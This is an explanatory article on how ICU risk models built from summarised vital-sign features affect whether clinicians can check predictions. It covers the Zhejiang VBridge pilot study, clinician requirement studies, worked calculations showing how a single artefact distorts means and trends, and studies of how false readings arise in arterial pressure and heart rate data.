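# Clinician trust in ICU risk models: how the presentation of summarised vital signs affects whether doctors can check a prediction

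## What an ICU risk model takes in, and what it means to check its prediction

An ICU risk model is a program that uses data the hospital already holds to estimate how likely a patient in intensive care is to suffer a particular harm, such as a complication after an operation. Clinicians can use the estimate to decide whom to watch more closely or treat earlier, but some estimates are wrong, and somebody at the bedside has to notice. This is hard, partly because many of these models take in summaries, such as the mean or slope of the heart rate over an operation, rather than the heart rates and blood pressures that the equipment recorded.

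In a project with researchers at MIT, doctors at a children's hospital in China looked at a model that predicted complications after heart surgery. Some of its inputs were summaries, such as the trend of a patient's heart rate over time. Zewe (2022), in *Building explainability into the components of machine-learning models*, reports for MIT's news office that the doctors did not understand how the software computed these values. They wanted to see how the summaries related to the original measurements so that they could pick out anomalies. In the researchers' own account, *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) write that the summarised inputs were harder to interpret than the original signal. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2021) report in *VBridge* that all six doctors wanted a way to look up the records behind an input. The six averaged 17 years of clinical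 work, so inexperience is unlikely to explain their difficulty. These three accounts describe one project at one hospital, so they count as a single observation.

### What can go wrong after heart surgery

About 8 in 1,000 newborns have a heart defect. In many repairs, a heart-lung machine does the work of the heart and lungs while the surgeon operates (cardiopulmonary bypass). Few children now die after heart surgery. In *Risk Models for Monitoring Postoperative Complication Rates After Paediatric Cardiac Surgery*, Mitchell, Espuny-Pujol and colleagues (2025) counted 361 deaths within 30 days among 23,423 episodes of surgery in England and Wales, or 1.5%. Serious complications were more frequent: 1,006 episodes involved an unplanned further intervention, 740 needed a machine to do the work of the kidneys, and 526 involved an acute neurological event.

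The Chinese hospital sorts complications into five groups. *Explainable machine-learning predictions for complications after pediatric congenital heart surgery* (Zeng, Hu and colleagues, 2021) defines them for a related model. One group is lung complications, which were the most common in that study, affecting 432 of 1,964 patients. Cardiac complications are heart problems other than arrhythmias, such as pumping too little blood, and arrhythmias are any heart rhythm other than the normal one. Infections include sepsis and infected wounds. The last group covers all other complications, such as blood clots and liver failure.

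These rates depend heavily on what the record reviewers counted as a complication. Cardiac complications of every kind affected 6.8% of those 1,964 children, but the review *Trends and Challenges in Noninvasive Hemodynamic Monitoring of Neonates Following Cardiac Surgery* puts the rate of low cardiac output syndrome alone, in which the blood brings the tissues too little oxygen, at 25 to 60%, and notes that the condition has no standard definition. *Arrhythmia Following Congenital Heart Disease Surgery in Oman* (Al Kaabi, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026) reports 49 cases of arrhythmia among 346 children (14.2%), about twice the Chinese study's 6.7%. A model trained on one hospital's labels predicts what that hospital called a complication, so clinicians need to know the hospital's definition to judge the model's output.

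A clinician who receives a prediction on the day of the operation may wait more than a week to learn whether it was right, because some complications appear late. Low cardiac output typically appears 6 to 18 hours after surgery, but in an earlier study that Mitchell's team draws on, kidney support began at a median of two days and unplanned reinterventions came at a median of nine.

### From readings to a probability

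*Predictive Factors for Prolonged Ventilatory Support in Infants* lists what one cardiac ICU tracks after surgery: heart rate and rhythm, arterial and central venous pressure, oxygen saturation, temperature, urine output, blood gases and a blood marker of strain on the heart. Monitors record some of these continuously, the laboratory reports results from samples, and nurses enter observations in the chart.

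A reading is one recorded measurement with its time, such as a heart rate of 105 at 14:10. A trace is the series of readings of one vital sign in time order, which software usually draws as a line. Most risk models cannot take in a trace directly, because operations differ in length and the model needs the same set of inputs for every patient. Developers therefore turn the data into features, which are single input values such as the patient's age or the duration of surgery. Software computes an aggregate feature from many readings over a period, called the feature's window. If a child's heart rate climbs evenly from 110 to 130 in a two-hour window, the mean is 120 and the trend, which is the slope of the straight line that best fits the readings, is 10 beats per minute per hour.

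Developers build the model by running a learning algorithm on the features of past patients whose outcomes they know. This produces a rule that turns a new patient's features into a probability. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, one child's estimated chance of a complication was 21%. If the model's probabilities are accurate, about 21 of every 100 children with that estimate will have a complication.

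Many systems also display contributions. A contribution is how much a feature raised or lowered one patient's predicted risk, according to an explanation method. To arrive at the 21%, the method started with the model's average output across its training patients, added every feature's contribution, and converted the sum into a probability.

Most models in this field use tables of features. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (Dong, Ke and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 190 studies published up to June 2023 and found that 93.7% used tabular data and 8.9% used physiological time series. About 44% used data recorded during the operation, and only about a third used any method to explain the model's output.

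Some models do not use summaries. Shickel, Loftus and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Dynamic Predictions of Postoperative Complications*, trained a neural network on minute-by-minute traces from adult surgery and compared it with logistic regression, a simpler statistical model that needed summary statistics. With data from surgery alone, the network was better at distinguishing patients who had a complication from those who did not for seven of nine complications. The two models differed in algorithm as well as input, so the comparison does not show how much accuracy summarising itself loses.

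Feeding in the whole trace doesn't make a model easy to check either. In the network that used all the data, how often staff measured oxygen saturation during surgery was among the three most important features for seven of the nine complications. The saturation values themselves were not in the top 20 for any complication, so a clinician who studied them to check a prediction would have been looking at the wrong feature.

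### The Zhejiang data and models

The six doctors worked at the Children's Hospital of Zhejiang University School of Medicine in Hangzhou. *PIC, a paediatric-specific intensive care database* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes the hospital's public Paediatric Intensive Care (PIC) database, which covers 12,881 children admitted to its intensive care units between 2010 and 2018. Anyone who completes a course on research with human subjects and signs a data use agreement can apply for access.

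Cheng and colleagues selected 1,826 patients from this database who had had heart surgery with bypass, of whom 456 (25.0%) developed complications. The team built five separate yes-or-no models, one for each type of complication, because a child can have several at once. For each type, software tried eight kinds of classifier and kept the one that performed best. The inputs included fixed facts, such as age, diagnosis and type of surgery, and features from three sources that change over time: 1,724,805 laboratory results, 450,989 chart entries and 754,213 vital-sign data points from surgery (about 413 per child). Each child's data were reduced to one row of features before reaching the models.

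The vital signs in this example come largely from the operating theatre, while the predictions concern the period after the operation. The hospital's anaesthesia system stored readings every five minutes during surgery, which means even the "original" readings are only a sample of what the monitor displayed. The ICUs had no system for storing bedside monitor readings, so for the rest of the stay PIC holds only the vital signs that nurses wrote down. An ICU doctor who opens the trace behind a prediction is therefore looking at readings from an operation that other people conducted.

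### Three questions to ask of a prediction

Checking means judging from the patient's own data whether a particular prediction deserves action. Fok (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argues that an explanation of a model's output is useful only so far as it lets a person verify that the output is correct, and that most tasks do not allow easy verification whatever the explanation method. Forecasts are a hard case, since nobody can verify on Monday that a child will have an infection on Friday. What a clinician can examine on Monday is the material the forecast rests on, and that examination comes down to three questions:

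- Are the readings real?
- Does the feature mean what the clinician takes it to mean?
- Does the prediction fit this patient?

A false reading that comes from the equipment or its handling rather than the patient's body is called an artefact. While developing their tool, Cheng and colleagues found a pattern that looked like cardiac arrest and traced it to a faulty sensor. The makers of the database had already removed or altered impossible entries and extreme outliers, so some false readings evidently survive cleaning. Cheng's team concedes that finding such defects currently depends on what the clinician already knows. An emergency physician in Atlanta, interviewed for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026), spoke of "a lot of garbage when it comes to vital signs". The Zhejiang doctors' request makes obvious sense here,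 because a sensor fault can have a recognisable shape in a trace, which is lost when the readings are reduced to a mean.

A clinician can misunderstand a feature even when the readings behind it are sound. Zytek and colleagues give an example from work on online courses, where a feature labelled "test grade over time" might be the slope of a line through the grades or the gap between the latest grade and the average. The same ambiguity occurs in the Zhejiang hospital's own research. "Trend" in Cheng's models is the slope of a fitted line, but "slope" in the 2021 model from the same hospital is the average size of the change from one blood pressure reading to the next, regardless of direction. For readings of 60, 80 and 60 taken five minutes apart, the fitted line is flat, while the average change is 4 units per minute. In the 2021 study, a smaller "slope" of systolic pressure went with a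 higher risk. A doctor who took a small slope to mean a steady course would be wrong about what the number measured, and a screen that showed only the feature's name and value would not correct the mistake.

Even when the readings are real and the doctor understands the feature, the doctor still has to judge whether it fits the patient. In one of Cheng's case studies, a two-month-old's pulse fell to 50 beats per minute at 3 p.m. and recovered by 5 p.m. The doctor recognised these as the hours on bypass, when a pump was doing the heart's work. A low mean pulse for that operation would be arithmetically correct but little direct evidence of how the infant's heart was coping. It might still be informative, because a long low stretch suggests a long bypass, and in the 2021 study median bypass time was 84.5 minutes in children who had complications and 56 minutes in those who did not. Deciding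 what such a value means for this child takes knowledge from outside the feature row, such as when bypass started and ended, which the 2021 team had no record of.

### Trust and appropriate reliance

Much research on clinicians and AI examines whether clinicians trust the AI. Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is whether the person actually follows the advice. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) argues that the two need different measures, because questionnaires are suited to measuring attitudes but may miss what people do. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, add that someone may trust a system highly without ever assessing its advice, or distrust it and still have to use it.

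Appropriate reliance means accepting a model's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting right output. These definitions need care when the output is a probability, because a doctor who sets aside a 21% estimate for good reasons has not made a mistake merely because the child later falls ill. Fok therefore distinguishes between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by the strategy behind it.

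The survey by Darla and colleagues measured attitudes. Of 57 clinicians, 43 said they would trust AI for a stable ward patient, but only 25 said so for a critically ill patient in the ICU. One interviewee's rule was "trust, but verify". The study used mock alerts and hypothetical cases, so it cannot show whether these clinicians would verify predictions successfully. The Zhejiang doctors' wish to see the original readings is also a stated need. It is a good reason to display the readings, but only a test can show whether doctors then catch more errors.

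To measure behaviour, researchers need cases where they know the correct answer. They record the clinician's answer before and after the advice, then count how often clinicians who were wrong switched to correct advice and how often clinicians who were right rejected incorrect advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists switched to correct advice in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%) and rejected incorrect advice in 487 of 569 (86%).

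*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) studied 46 physicians working with CORA, a language-model system that cites sources the physicians could check. They adopted CORA's correct advice in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong. In the cases where they had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer 64.6% of the time and gave it up about a third of the time, though this estimate is rough (the 95% interval for keeping it runs from 51% to 78%). When they judged that the citations supported CORA's answer, they adopted correct advice more readily but were also worse at resisting wrong advice.

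## Finding out what clinicians need before designing anything

Cheng and colleagues ran a pilot study before they settled the design of VBridge, their tool for showing predictions alongside patient records. The Zhejiang doctors' request for the original readings came from this study. The pilot was small, but the researchers noted which doctor asked for what, so a designer can see how many doctors made each request.

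### The Zhejiang pilot study

The participants were six doctors, three men and three women, labelled P1 to P6. No nurses took part. P1 and P2 were chief physicians in the cardiac ICU, with 20 and 29 years of experience. The other four were residents in the cardiology department. P3 had 24 years of experience, and the other three had between 8.5 and 13.

The researchers built a demonstration model that predicted complications after surgery, to give the doctors something to react to. A data scientist at the hospital, also an author of the paper, helped choose a small set of features. The researchers used SHAP, a method based on Shapley values from game theory, to calculate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. They then interviewed each doctor for an hour, during which they taught some basic machine-learning concepts, showed a rough mock-up of the display and asked what the doctor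 understood and was concerned about. They drafted a list of requirements from the answers and spent the next three months building a working prototype, meeting the data scientist every week to check it against the list.

The researchers took the prototype to P2, P3 and P5, one at a time. Each doctor explored it freely, then worked through several prediction tasks while explaining aloud what they were looking at and why. The researchers took notes, recorded how the doctors used the prototype, and discussed it with them afterwards.

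Cheng's team identified three obstacles from these sessions and earlier literature. First, the features were unfamiliar. A doctor knows what a high pulse is, but may not know what counts as a high standard deviation or a high trend, or what either would imply. Second, the explanations didn't connect the features to the laboratory reports and vital signs on the anaesthetic machine that doctors usually base decisions on. Third, a list of feature contributions alone gave doctors no way to compare the model's reasoning with medical evidence, so the team proposed adding statistics from similar patients.

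The seven requirements follow from these obstacles. Two of them involve a reference range, which is the span of values treated as normal, computed here from a group of comparable patients.

| Requirement | Who asked | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange features in a hierarchy | All six | Hundreds of features are hard to explore; the mean, standard deviation and trend of the pulse can sit together |
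| Give features a reference range | All six | Most needed for unfamiliar values such as standard deviation and trend |
| Let users sort, filter and experiment | All six, for different ends | P1, P3, P4 and P5 wanted only the features that raised the risk most; P2 and P6 also wanted those that lowered it; P1 and P2 wanted to change abnormal values and see the effect |
| Give an overview of the patient's records | P2, P6 | Saves time in getting to know a patient's background |
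| Show detailed records with reference ranges | P1, P3, P4, P5 | P1 wanted to know whether a value lay within the 95% interval for similar patients |
| Link each feature to the records behind it | All six | P5 put the search by hand at 10 to 20 minutes |
| Highlight the periods that most influenced a feature | P1, P3, P5 | P1 cared about periods more than single points, which might be errors |

"All six" is stronger evidence in some rows than in others. The doctors "agreed with the idea" of grouping features, which suggests that the researchers had proposed it. The wish to check the original records looks more like the doctors' own, and P5 gave a practical reason for it. Nobody timed the 10 to 20 minutes, but even 10 is more than many ICU clinicians could spare, and if the search takes 20, they will leave most predictions unchecked. In *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians'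 needs and developers' goals* (Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues, 2023), a senior doctor in a neurological ICU in Zurich wanted to know within minutes whether a high risk score made sense, because these patients can deteriorate very quickly.

Two of the requests need care before anyone builds them. P1 prefers to look at periods, which is a sensible way to read a trace because one odd point may well be an artefact. But the software that computes the feature doesn't distinguish artefacts from real readings, so a single false reading can still shift the mean or the slope. If the screen highlights only sustained periods, the doctor may never see the reading that distorted the feature.

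The other is P1 and P2's wish to change a value and see how the prediction changes. Bienefeld and colleagues considered a similar function but worried that it could mislead doctors. A doctor who lowers the value for creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, in the tool and sees the risk score fall might conclude that lowering the patient's creatinine would reduce the actual risk. That conclusion would not follow, because their model had learned only which values tend to accompany the outcome. The function can show how the model behaves, and a designer would want to know whether that is what P1 and P2 wanted.

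In the pilot, six doctors at one hospital wanted a way to go back to the records after an introduction to machine learning and a look at a mock-up. The researchers did not measure distrust. They did not count how often the doctors rejected a prediction, and they had no comparison group that saw the same model with the readings already attached. Zewe's article for MIT says experts often distrust models because they don't understand the features, which may be true, but the pilot did not test it.

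### Records first or model first

While the doctors used the prototype, Cheng's team noticed that they worked in two different orders. Senior clinicians preferred to begin with the records. They read the patient's profile, formed a hypothesis and looked for records that might be relevant, such as the level of lactate during surgery (lactate builds up when tissues are short of oxygen). They made their own prediction before looking at the model's. If the model gave weight to the factors they had thought risky, they trusted it more. If it did not, they went back to the records behind the features in question, and either rejected the prediction or learned something from it.

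Clinicians who had no clear diagnosis in mind began with the model's list of contributions and picked out features to investigate. They compared the contribution of a familiar feature, such as pulse, with what they expected. For an unfamiliar feature, such as the trend of systolic blood pressure, they opened the original readings. Sometimes the readings did not settle the question, so they looked for other records from the same time.

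The evidence for a link with seniority is weak. The team says it drew both patterns from the second session, which only P2, P3 and P5 attended, yet it names P1 as one of the senior clinicians who began with the records. P2 was also the only chief physician in that session, and the only participant from the ICU. What clinicians looked at first could just as well depend on their department or on how puzzling the case was.

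The order in which doctors see the records and the prediction still matters for checking. A doctor who has already made a prediction can compare it with the model's, whereas one who sees the model's answer first may look for evidence that supports it. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work on this confirmation bias and say that they have not fully evaluated its effect on people using their tool. Reading the records first does not always expose a wrong prediction. If a faulty sensor has misled both the doctor and the model, they will agree, and the doctor will trust the wrong prediction more. Still, clinicians who want to start with the records need a screen that does not show the risk score as soon as it opens.

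### What clinicians in other ICUs wanted

Clinicians at a second children's hospital used original readings for much the same purpose. In *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* (Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser, 2020), 21 nurses and doctors in Pittsburgh reviewed displays for a model that estimated a child's risk of dying in hospital. Each of three groups met for about 90 minutes to discuss the model, criticise five prototypes and fill in a questionnaire. All the prototypes showed contributions, a table of feature values and a plot of the original laboratory results and vital signs.

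Participants often used the plot to check values that might be errors and to work out what was normal for the child. It also helped them with features that described change over time, such as "Cr change from min > 0.35", which means that the latest creatinine result was more than 0.35 above the patient's lowest. Participants wanted to see the size of the rise, the current value and the minimum, and they suggested plainer wording for the feature. They also asked the designers to mark the points on the plot that the software had used to compute it.

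This adds to the Zhejiang pilot because the Pittsburgh clinicians used the readings as well as asking for them. However, they did so in a discussion, with no patient waiting, and Barda and colleagues did not test whether the clinicians were right about which values were errors.

Clinicians elsewhere have also asked for "trends", by which they usually mean a view of how the readings have moved. *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (Clark, Wragg and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with four nurses and three resident doctors from an ICU in Bristol, one of whom said "it's all about the trend". In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026), ten of 14 Australian ICU clinicians preferred information they could act on, such as physiological trends, to standalone routine figures. These requests probably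 don't conflict with what the Zhejiang doctors wanted, because the feature called "trend" in the Zhejiang models is a single number. A designer who asks clinicians whether they would like to see trends will hear yes, and may then display the same number that the Zhejiang doctors could not interpret.

Reference ranges raise a similar problem. A Bristol nurse said that a blood pressure of 120/80 is normal in general but quite abnormal for certain patients, and some of the Pittsburgh clinicians suggested baselines specific to the child's age or to the individual child. The Zhejiang doctors had agreed to a comparison with similar patients, but that may not be specific enough. Some children with heart defects live with an oxygen saturation that would be alarming in others, so the useful comparison for them is with their own earlier readings.

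Clinicians also wanted to know what was happening to the patient when a reading was taken. Those in Pittsburgh gave the example of a low score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates consciousness. The score is much less worrying if the child was sedated and paralysed at the time, but the prototypes did not show whether this was the case.

People may also ask for things at the start of a project that turn out to be of little use to them. The Zurich project involved 112 clinicians and developers, and its tool predicted delayed cerebral ischaemia, a shortage of blood to part of the brain that can follow a haemorrhage. At the outset, the clinicians and developers agreed that explanations were important. The developers then produced a heat map showing how each laboratory value's contribution to the prediction changed over time. One senior doctor responded, "I am not a mathematician", and wanted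 to know what the staff had done on the day the risk was high, such as whether they had ordered a scan, and whether the patient had gone on to develop the condition. The same doctor had no trouble with the contributions of facts known at admission. Another doctor said this was because those facts were severity grades whose relation to the condition is well established. But the prototype showed the grades in a bar chart and the laboratory values in a heat map, so the difficulty could have come from the format, the less established features, or both.

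### Nurses, doctors and experience

Because the Zhejiang pilot had no nurses, its requirements may not suit the people who spend the most time at the bedside. In Pittsburgh, the nurses wanted a simple, fixed display with information they could act on, such as an alert to an important change or grounds for asking a doctor to come. The doctors wanted help deciding which patients to see first and preferred a display they could explore. But all the nurses attended the same session, so part of the difference could come from how that conversation went.

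*Engaging Multidisciplinary Clinical Users in the Design* (Helman and colleagues, 2023), a study of a display for an instability risk score, dealt with this better. Its 23 participants were 11 nurses and 12 "medical providers", nine of them physicians. In each of two rounds, the researchers held one group session with nurses, one with providers and one with both, and they revised the display between rounds. The nurses stressed the need for objective information that would help them communicate, and for the screen to be in the best place. The providers were more concerned with whether they could interpret the display's recommendations, and they worried that trainees would stop thinking critically. Both groups liked seeing vital signs, treatments and the course of the risk in one view. Neither wanted to give the score much weight in decisions until it had proved trustworthy.

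One small study suggests that nurses prefer an uncluttered screen but still want access to the data when something looks wrong. In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, Zerlik and colleagues, 2026), four doctors and four nurses at a German hospital reviewed a mock-up of a system that recommends ventilator settings. They compared three versions of a screen listing the system's inputs. The doctors chose the fullest, which gave every value and the time it was recorded, and the nurses chose the barest, which showed only whether each input was available. But the nurses asked for more than the doctors did from a warning about highly unusual inputs. They wanted it to state the exact value and lead straight to the raw data, and they wanted to be able to correct a wrong entry by hand. The doctors also wanted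 a way to get from the warning to the inputs, but they did not need the warning itself to state the value.

The doctors in that study objected to the name "outlier warning" because clinicians might think it referred to an abnormal value in the patient. They proposed "input warning" instead. Someone checking a prediction most needs to distinguish a sick patient from a bad reading, and the old name blurred that distinction.

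Jung's two groups differed in more than profession. The doctors had helped with earlier stages of the project and the nurses had not, and the researchers added more introduction to the nurses' session. Experience may also matter. Two of the clinicians Rahman and colleagues interviewed mentioned it, and one, a senior nurse, thought junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did. However, participants in that study saw only correct predictions, and a senior clinician who has little use for an explanation when the model is right may still want the readings when it is wrong.

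### Users who prefer summaries

Not everyone who worked with the same MIT group wanted original data. Zewe reports that a group of learning scientists preferred aggregated features. They wanted related features grouped under a term they understood, such as "participation", rather than to see the number of posts a student had made on a discussion forum.

Other users of the group's models leaned towards either detailed data or summaries. Security analysts had to decide whether an attacker controlled a computer on their network. Zytek and colleagues found that the relevant log entries helped these analysts more than features such as the number of failed requests, because they needed to see the particular domain names involved. The model for social workers who screened reports of child abuse used more than 400 features, and the researchers thought that adding related counts together could relieve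 some of the overload.

A likely explanation for the split is that people prefer the terms in which they already think about their work. Teachers talk about participation, and doctors read pulse traces every day, but hardly anyone at a bedside thinks about the slope of systolic pressure across a whole operation. Aggregation alone can't explain the split, because all six Zhejiang doctors liked the idea of grouping features, and doctors everywhere use the Glasgow Coma Scale, which adds up scores for eye opening, speech and movement. The MIT group did not test whether familiar terms explain the split, and its projects differed in much besides the users. The source data still matters despite the learning scientists' preference, since Zytek's team also stresses that users need to understand fully where a concept like participation comes from.

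### How to ask

A hospital therefore can't use the seven Zhejiang requirements as a specification. It has to ask its own staff what they need, and the strengths and gaps of these studies suggest how.

1. Recruit the people who will use the display, including nurses and junior doctors, and make sure that some of them have had no part in the project. Meet each profession separately before bringing them together, so that the doctors don't set the terms for the nurses.

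2. Before showing anyone a mock-up, ask each clinician to judge the risk of a few past patients from the ordinary record. Note which records they open, in what order and for how long. This replaces an estimate like P5's with a measurement, and it shows how they work before the model has had any influence.

3. Test whether they understand the features. People can say they understand "trend" and mean something else by it. Zytek and colleagues describe a survey that gave 35 people the definition and formula of each feature and asked them to calculate its value from new data. For clinicians, it might be enough to show two heart rate traces and ask which has the higher trend.

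4. Try the prototype on real cases, some with a wrong prediction and some with a known artefact. Jung and colleagues used synthetic data and no patient cases, and Rahman and colleagues used only correct predictions, so neither team could see what clinicians reach for when the model has made a mistake. If half the participants see the features alone and the other half can also open the readings, the team will have the comparison that the Zhejiang pilot lacked.

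5. For every request, write down who made it, whether anyone had suggested it to them, and what they would do with the result. Then revise the prototype and go back to the same people, along with a few who have never seen it.

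## Computing summaries from readings, and the errors they hide

The Zhejiang doctors did not know how software turned a heart rate trace into a single number. Working through the short calculation by hand shows how one false reading can change the summary without leaving a visible sign.

### The formulas

Suppose a window contains n readings, x₁ to xₙ, taken at times t₁ to tₙ. In the formulas below, x̄ is the mean of the readings, t̄ is the mean of the times, and Σ means "add up over all the readings".

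| Feature | Formula | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Σxᵢ / n | The general level | The order of the readings and how much they varied |
| Standard deviation | √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / n] | The typical distance from the mean | The order, and whether the readings rose or fell |
| Trend | Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(xᵢ − x̄) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² | The average direction and speed of change | The level, and any jump or bend on the way |
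| Minimum and maximum | Smallest and largest xᵢ | The most extreme values | When they occurred and how long they lasted |
| Count | n | How often someone or something recorded a value | The values themselves |

Some software divides by n − 1 rather than n when calculating the standard deviation, which makes the result slightly larger. A clinician who recomputes the figure therefore needs to know which version the model uses.

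Models usually use several of these summaries at once. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients*, Karim, Kim and Jeong (2026) reduced each of six vital signs to its mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum, first value and last value. Their data covered 51,598 adults in MIMIC-IV, a Boston hospital database.

### Two patients with the same mean

Patients A and B each have a heart rate reading every 10 minutes. A's heart rate climbs steadily. B's stays at 105 until the last reading, which is an artefact.

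| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 100, 104, 108, 112, 116, 120 | 105, 105, 105, 105, 105, 135 |
| Mean | 110 | 110 |
| Trend (beats per minute per hour) | 24 | 25.7 |
| Standard deviation | 6.8 | 11.2 |
| Trend without the last reading | 24 | 0 |

Nothing has happened to B, but from the mean and trend alone, B appears to be in the same condition as A and getting worse slightly faster.

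The trend formula multiplies each reading by its distance in time from the middle of the window, so errors in the first and last readings change the slope most. B's last reading is 30 beats too high, and this error accounts for the entire slope of 25.7. The same error in the third reading, close to the middle, would have changed the slope by only 5.1, and in the opposite direction. Either error would raise the mean by 5.

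The standard deviations do differ, and someone who knew what to look for could use them to find the problem. When six evenly spaced readings lie on a straight line, their standard deviation is about 1.7 times the step between readings. A's step is 4, which gives 6.8, as in the table. B's fitted line rises by about 4.3 per reading, so a steady climb would give about 7.3. The actual figure is 11.2, so B's heart rate can't have climbed steadily.

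Hardly anyone will do this at a bedside, and it would not prove that the reading was false. A sudden fast arrhythmia in B could have produced the same six readings, and therefore the same features. A clinician can see at a glance from the trace that the last reading is far from the others, but has to wait for the next reading or check another signal to find out whether it is real.

A developer could choose a more robust formula, such as the median of the slopes between every pair of readings. This gives 24 for A and zero for B, because 10 of B's 15 pairs are flat. But it would also give zero if the jump to 135 were real.

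### Choosing the window

Developers choose how much time each window covers. Cheng's vital-sign features cover an operation, while *Cardiorespiratory signatures of necrotizing enterocolitis* used 10-minute windows for heart rate and oxygen saturation in very small newborns. *Predicting pulmonary hemorrhage in very low birth weight infants* also used 10-minute windows, then averaged the results by the hour.

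A long window reduces the effect of a single false reading on the summary, but it also reduces the effect of short real events. A line fitted over a long window may also not show the changes that occurred. If a child's pulse falls during bypass and recovers afterwards, the trend over the whole operation can be close to zero. A short window follows events more closely but usually contains fewer readings, so each one has more influence.

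Frequent readings reduce the effect of brief faults. If the monitor had stored B's heart rate every minute for an hour, a last reading 30 beats per minute too high would have changed the slope by only about 3 beats per minute per hour. But a loose sensor can produce false values for many minutes, and frequent sampling then just records more of them.

The software also cannot compute a summary until the window closes. Karim's team summarised the first 24 hours in intensive care, so their model cannot produce an estimate before a patient's second day. They had to exclude 13,685 patients, nearly all because their stay was shorter than 24 hours.

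### Uneven readings and gaps

The ordinary mean gives every reading the same weight, whatever the time between them. This is harmless when a machine stores a value every five minutes, but nurses tend to measure more often when they are worried. Suppose a nurse records a heart rate of 110 at 13:00, 14:00 and 15:00, then 140 every ten minutes from 15:10 to 16:00. The mean of the nine readings is 130. Weighting each reading by the time until the next one gives a mean of about 118. Both are legitimate, but the first depends partly on how often the nurse took readings.

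Vital signs are recorded at different rates. *Feasibility of a German High-Frequency Neonatal and Pediatric Intensive Care Dataset* lists heart rate once a second and cuff blood pressure only intermittently. Developers often handle this by dividing the stay into hours. *Learning Patient Representations from Partial Observations through Reconstruction and Latent Prediction* (2026), which used the Zhejiang hospital's PIC database among others, kept only the latest value of most measurements in each hour. A fall in blood pressure at 14:20 that had passed by the 14:50 reading would be missing from the model's input.

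A stored reading may already be a summary. At a hospital in Utrecht, the anaesthesia record kept one arterial pressure per minute, the median of 12 values from the monitor.

### How false readings arise

*Artifacts annotations in anesthesia blood pressure data by man and machine* (Pasma, Wesselink and colleagues, 2020) reports a study at that hospital. Two trained observers sat in on parts of 88 adult operations and noted every disturbance in the arterial pressure signal, which comes from a fluid-filled line in an artery. Of 5,711 stored readings, 349 (6.1%) overlapped with a disturbance of any length, and 118 (2.1%) overlapped with one for more than 30 seconds.

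A pressure sensor at the wrong height was the most common cause of the longer disturbances, accounting for 37 of the 118. Staff taking blood from the line caused 23, and sensor problems or patient movement caused another 23. In 18 cases, a cuff was measuring blood pressure at the same time.

These faults distort different features. Flushing the line produces a spike, which raises the maximum and the standard deviation. A sensor 10 centimetres too low adds about 7 mmHg to every reading, which raises the mean by the same amount but doesn't affect the standard deviation or trend. If someone corrects the height halfway through the window, the trend will show a fall in pressure that never occurred.

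Pressure lines can also distort the signal for long periods. *Applied physiology at the bedside* lists air bubbles, clots and kinks as common causes of overdamping. This flattens the pressure wave, so the systolic value reads too low and the diastolic too high. Underdamping exaggerates the wave. *Cardiac Output Monitoring by Pulse Contour Analysis* cites an estimate that about 30% of arterial waveforms in ICUs have one of these faults. This is many times the Utrecht rate, probably because Pasma's team counted visible disturbances, whereas a damped line can produce believable numbers for hours. Staff can test the line by flushing it briefly and watching how the signal settles, though the flush may enter the record as a very high pressure.

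Heart rate readings can also be wrong because the monitor miscounts beats. It counts them by detecting a sharp spike in the heart's electrical signal. If it counts another part of the signal as a second beat, the displayed rate can double, and if it misses beats, the rate drops. *Automatic online detection of atrial fibrillation based on symbolic dynamics* attributes most outliers in the intervals between beats to such errors. When an electrode comes off, the monitor may report that the heart has stopped.

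*Robust parameter extraction for decision support using multimodal intensive care data* points out that false readings (artefacts) become more frequent when activity raises a patient's heart rate. They are also more common among extreme values. In *Machine learning can classify vital sign alerts as real or artifact*, Hravnak, Chen and colleagues (2015) asked four experts to label alerts from a ward for patients who need close monitoring. Of the breathing-rate alerts that the experts could classify, 132 were real and 25 (16%) were artefacts. The ward and the signal differ from those in Utrecht, but a higher rate is expected because only extreme values set off an alert. This is a reason to be especially suspicious of features such as the minimum and maximum. Karim's team used both and applied no range filter to the vital signs, although they knew that the data contained rare extreme values.

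People introduce errors when they write values down. *Assessment of Electronic Clinical Monitoring Systems in the Pediatric Intensive Care Unit* (Pham, Tachinardi and colleagues, 2026) compared charted vital signs with the monitor's own record for 27 ventilated children. The median difference in heart rate was 11.4 beats per minute, and the largest was 87. Some of the difference may come from timing, because a child's heart rate can change between the moment a nurse looks at the monitor and the time recorded in the chart. Nurses entered all the ICU vital signs in PIC, so these values are open to the same errors. PIC also contains at least one blood pH of 2.2 × 10¹⁰, when the normal value is about 7.4. Anyone who saw that number on a screen would recognise the error, but including it in a mean might badly distort a model's prediction.

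### Finding artefacts after the event

A clinician who opens a trace may not spot the artefacts in it. After the Utrecht operations, a member of Pasma's team reviewed the stored readings using the full health record but not the observers' notes. The reviewer marked 124 readings as artefacts. Only 38 of these were among the 118 artefacts the observers had identified live, so the reviewer missed 68% of the observers' artefacts.

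The reviewer found 20 of the 37 readings with a sensor at the wrong height, but only 3 of the 23 with sensor trouble or movement. Unlike the observers in the operating theatre, the reviewer could not see the patient move. Some disturbances may also have barely changed the stored value, since the system kept the median of each minute.

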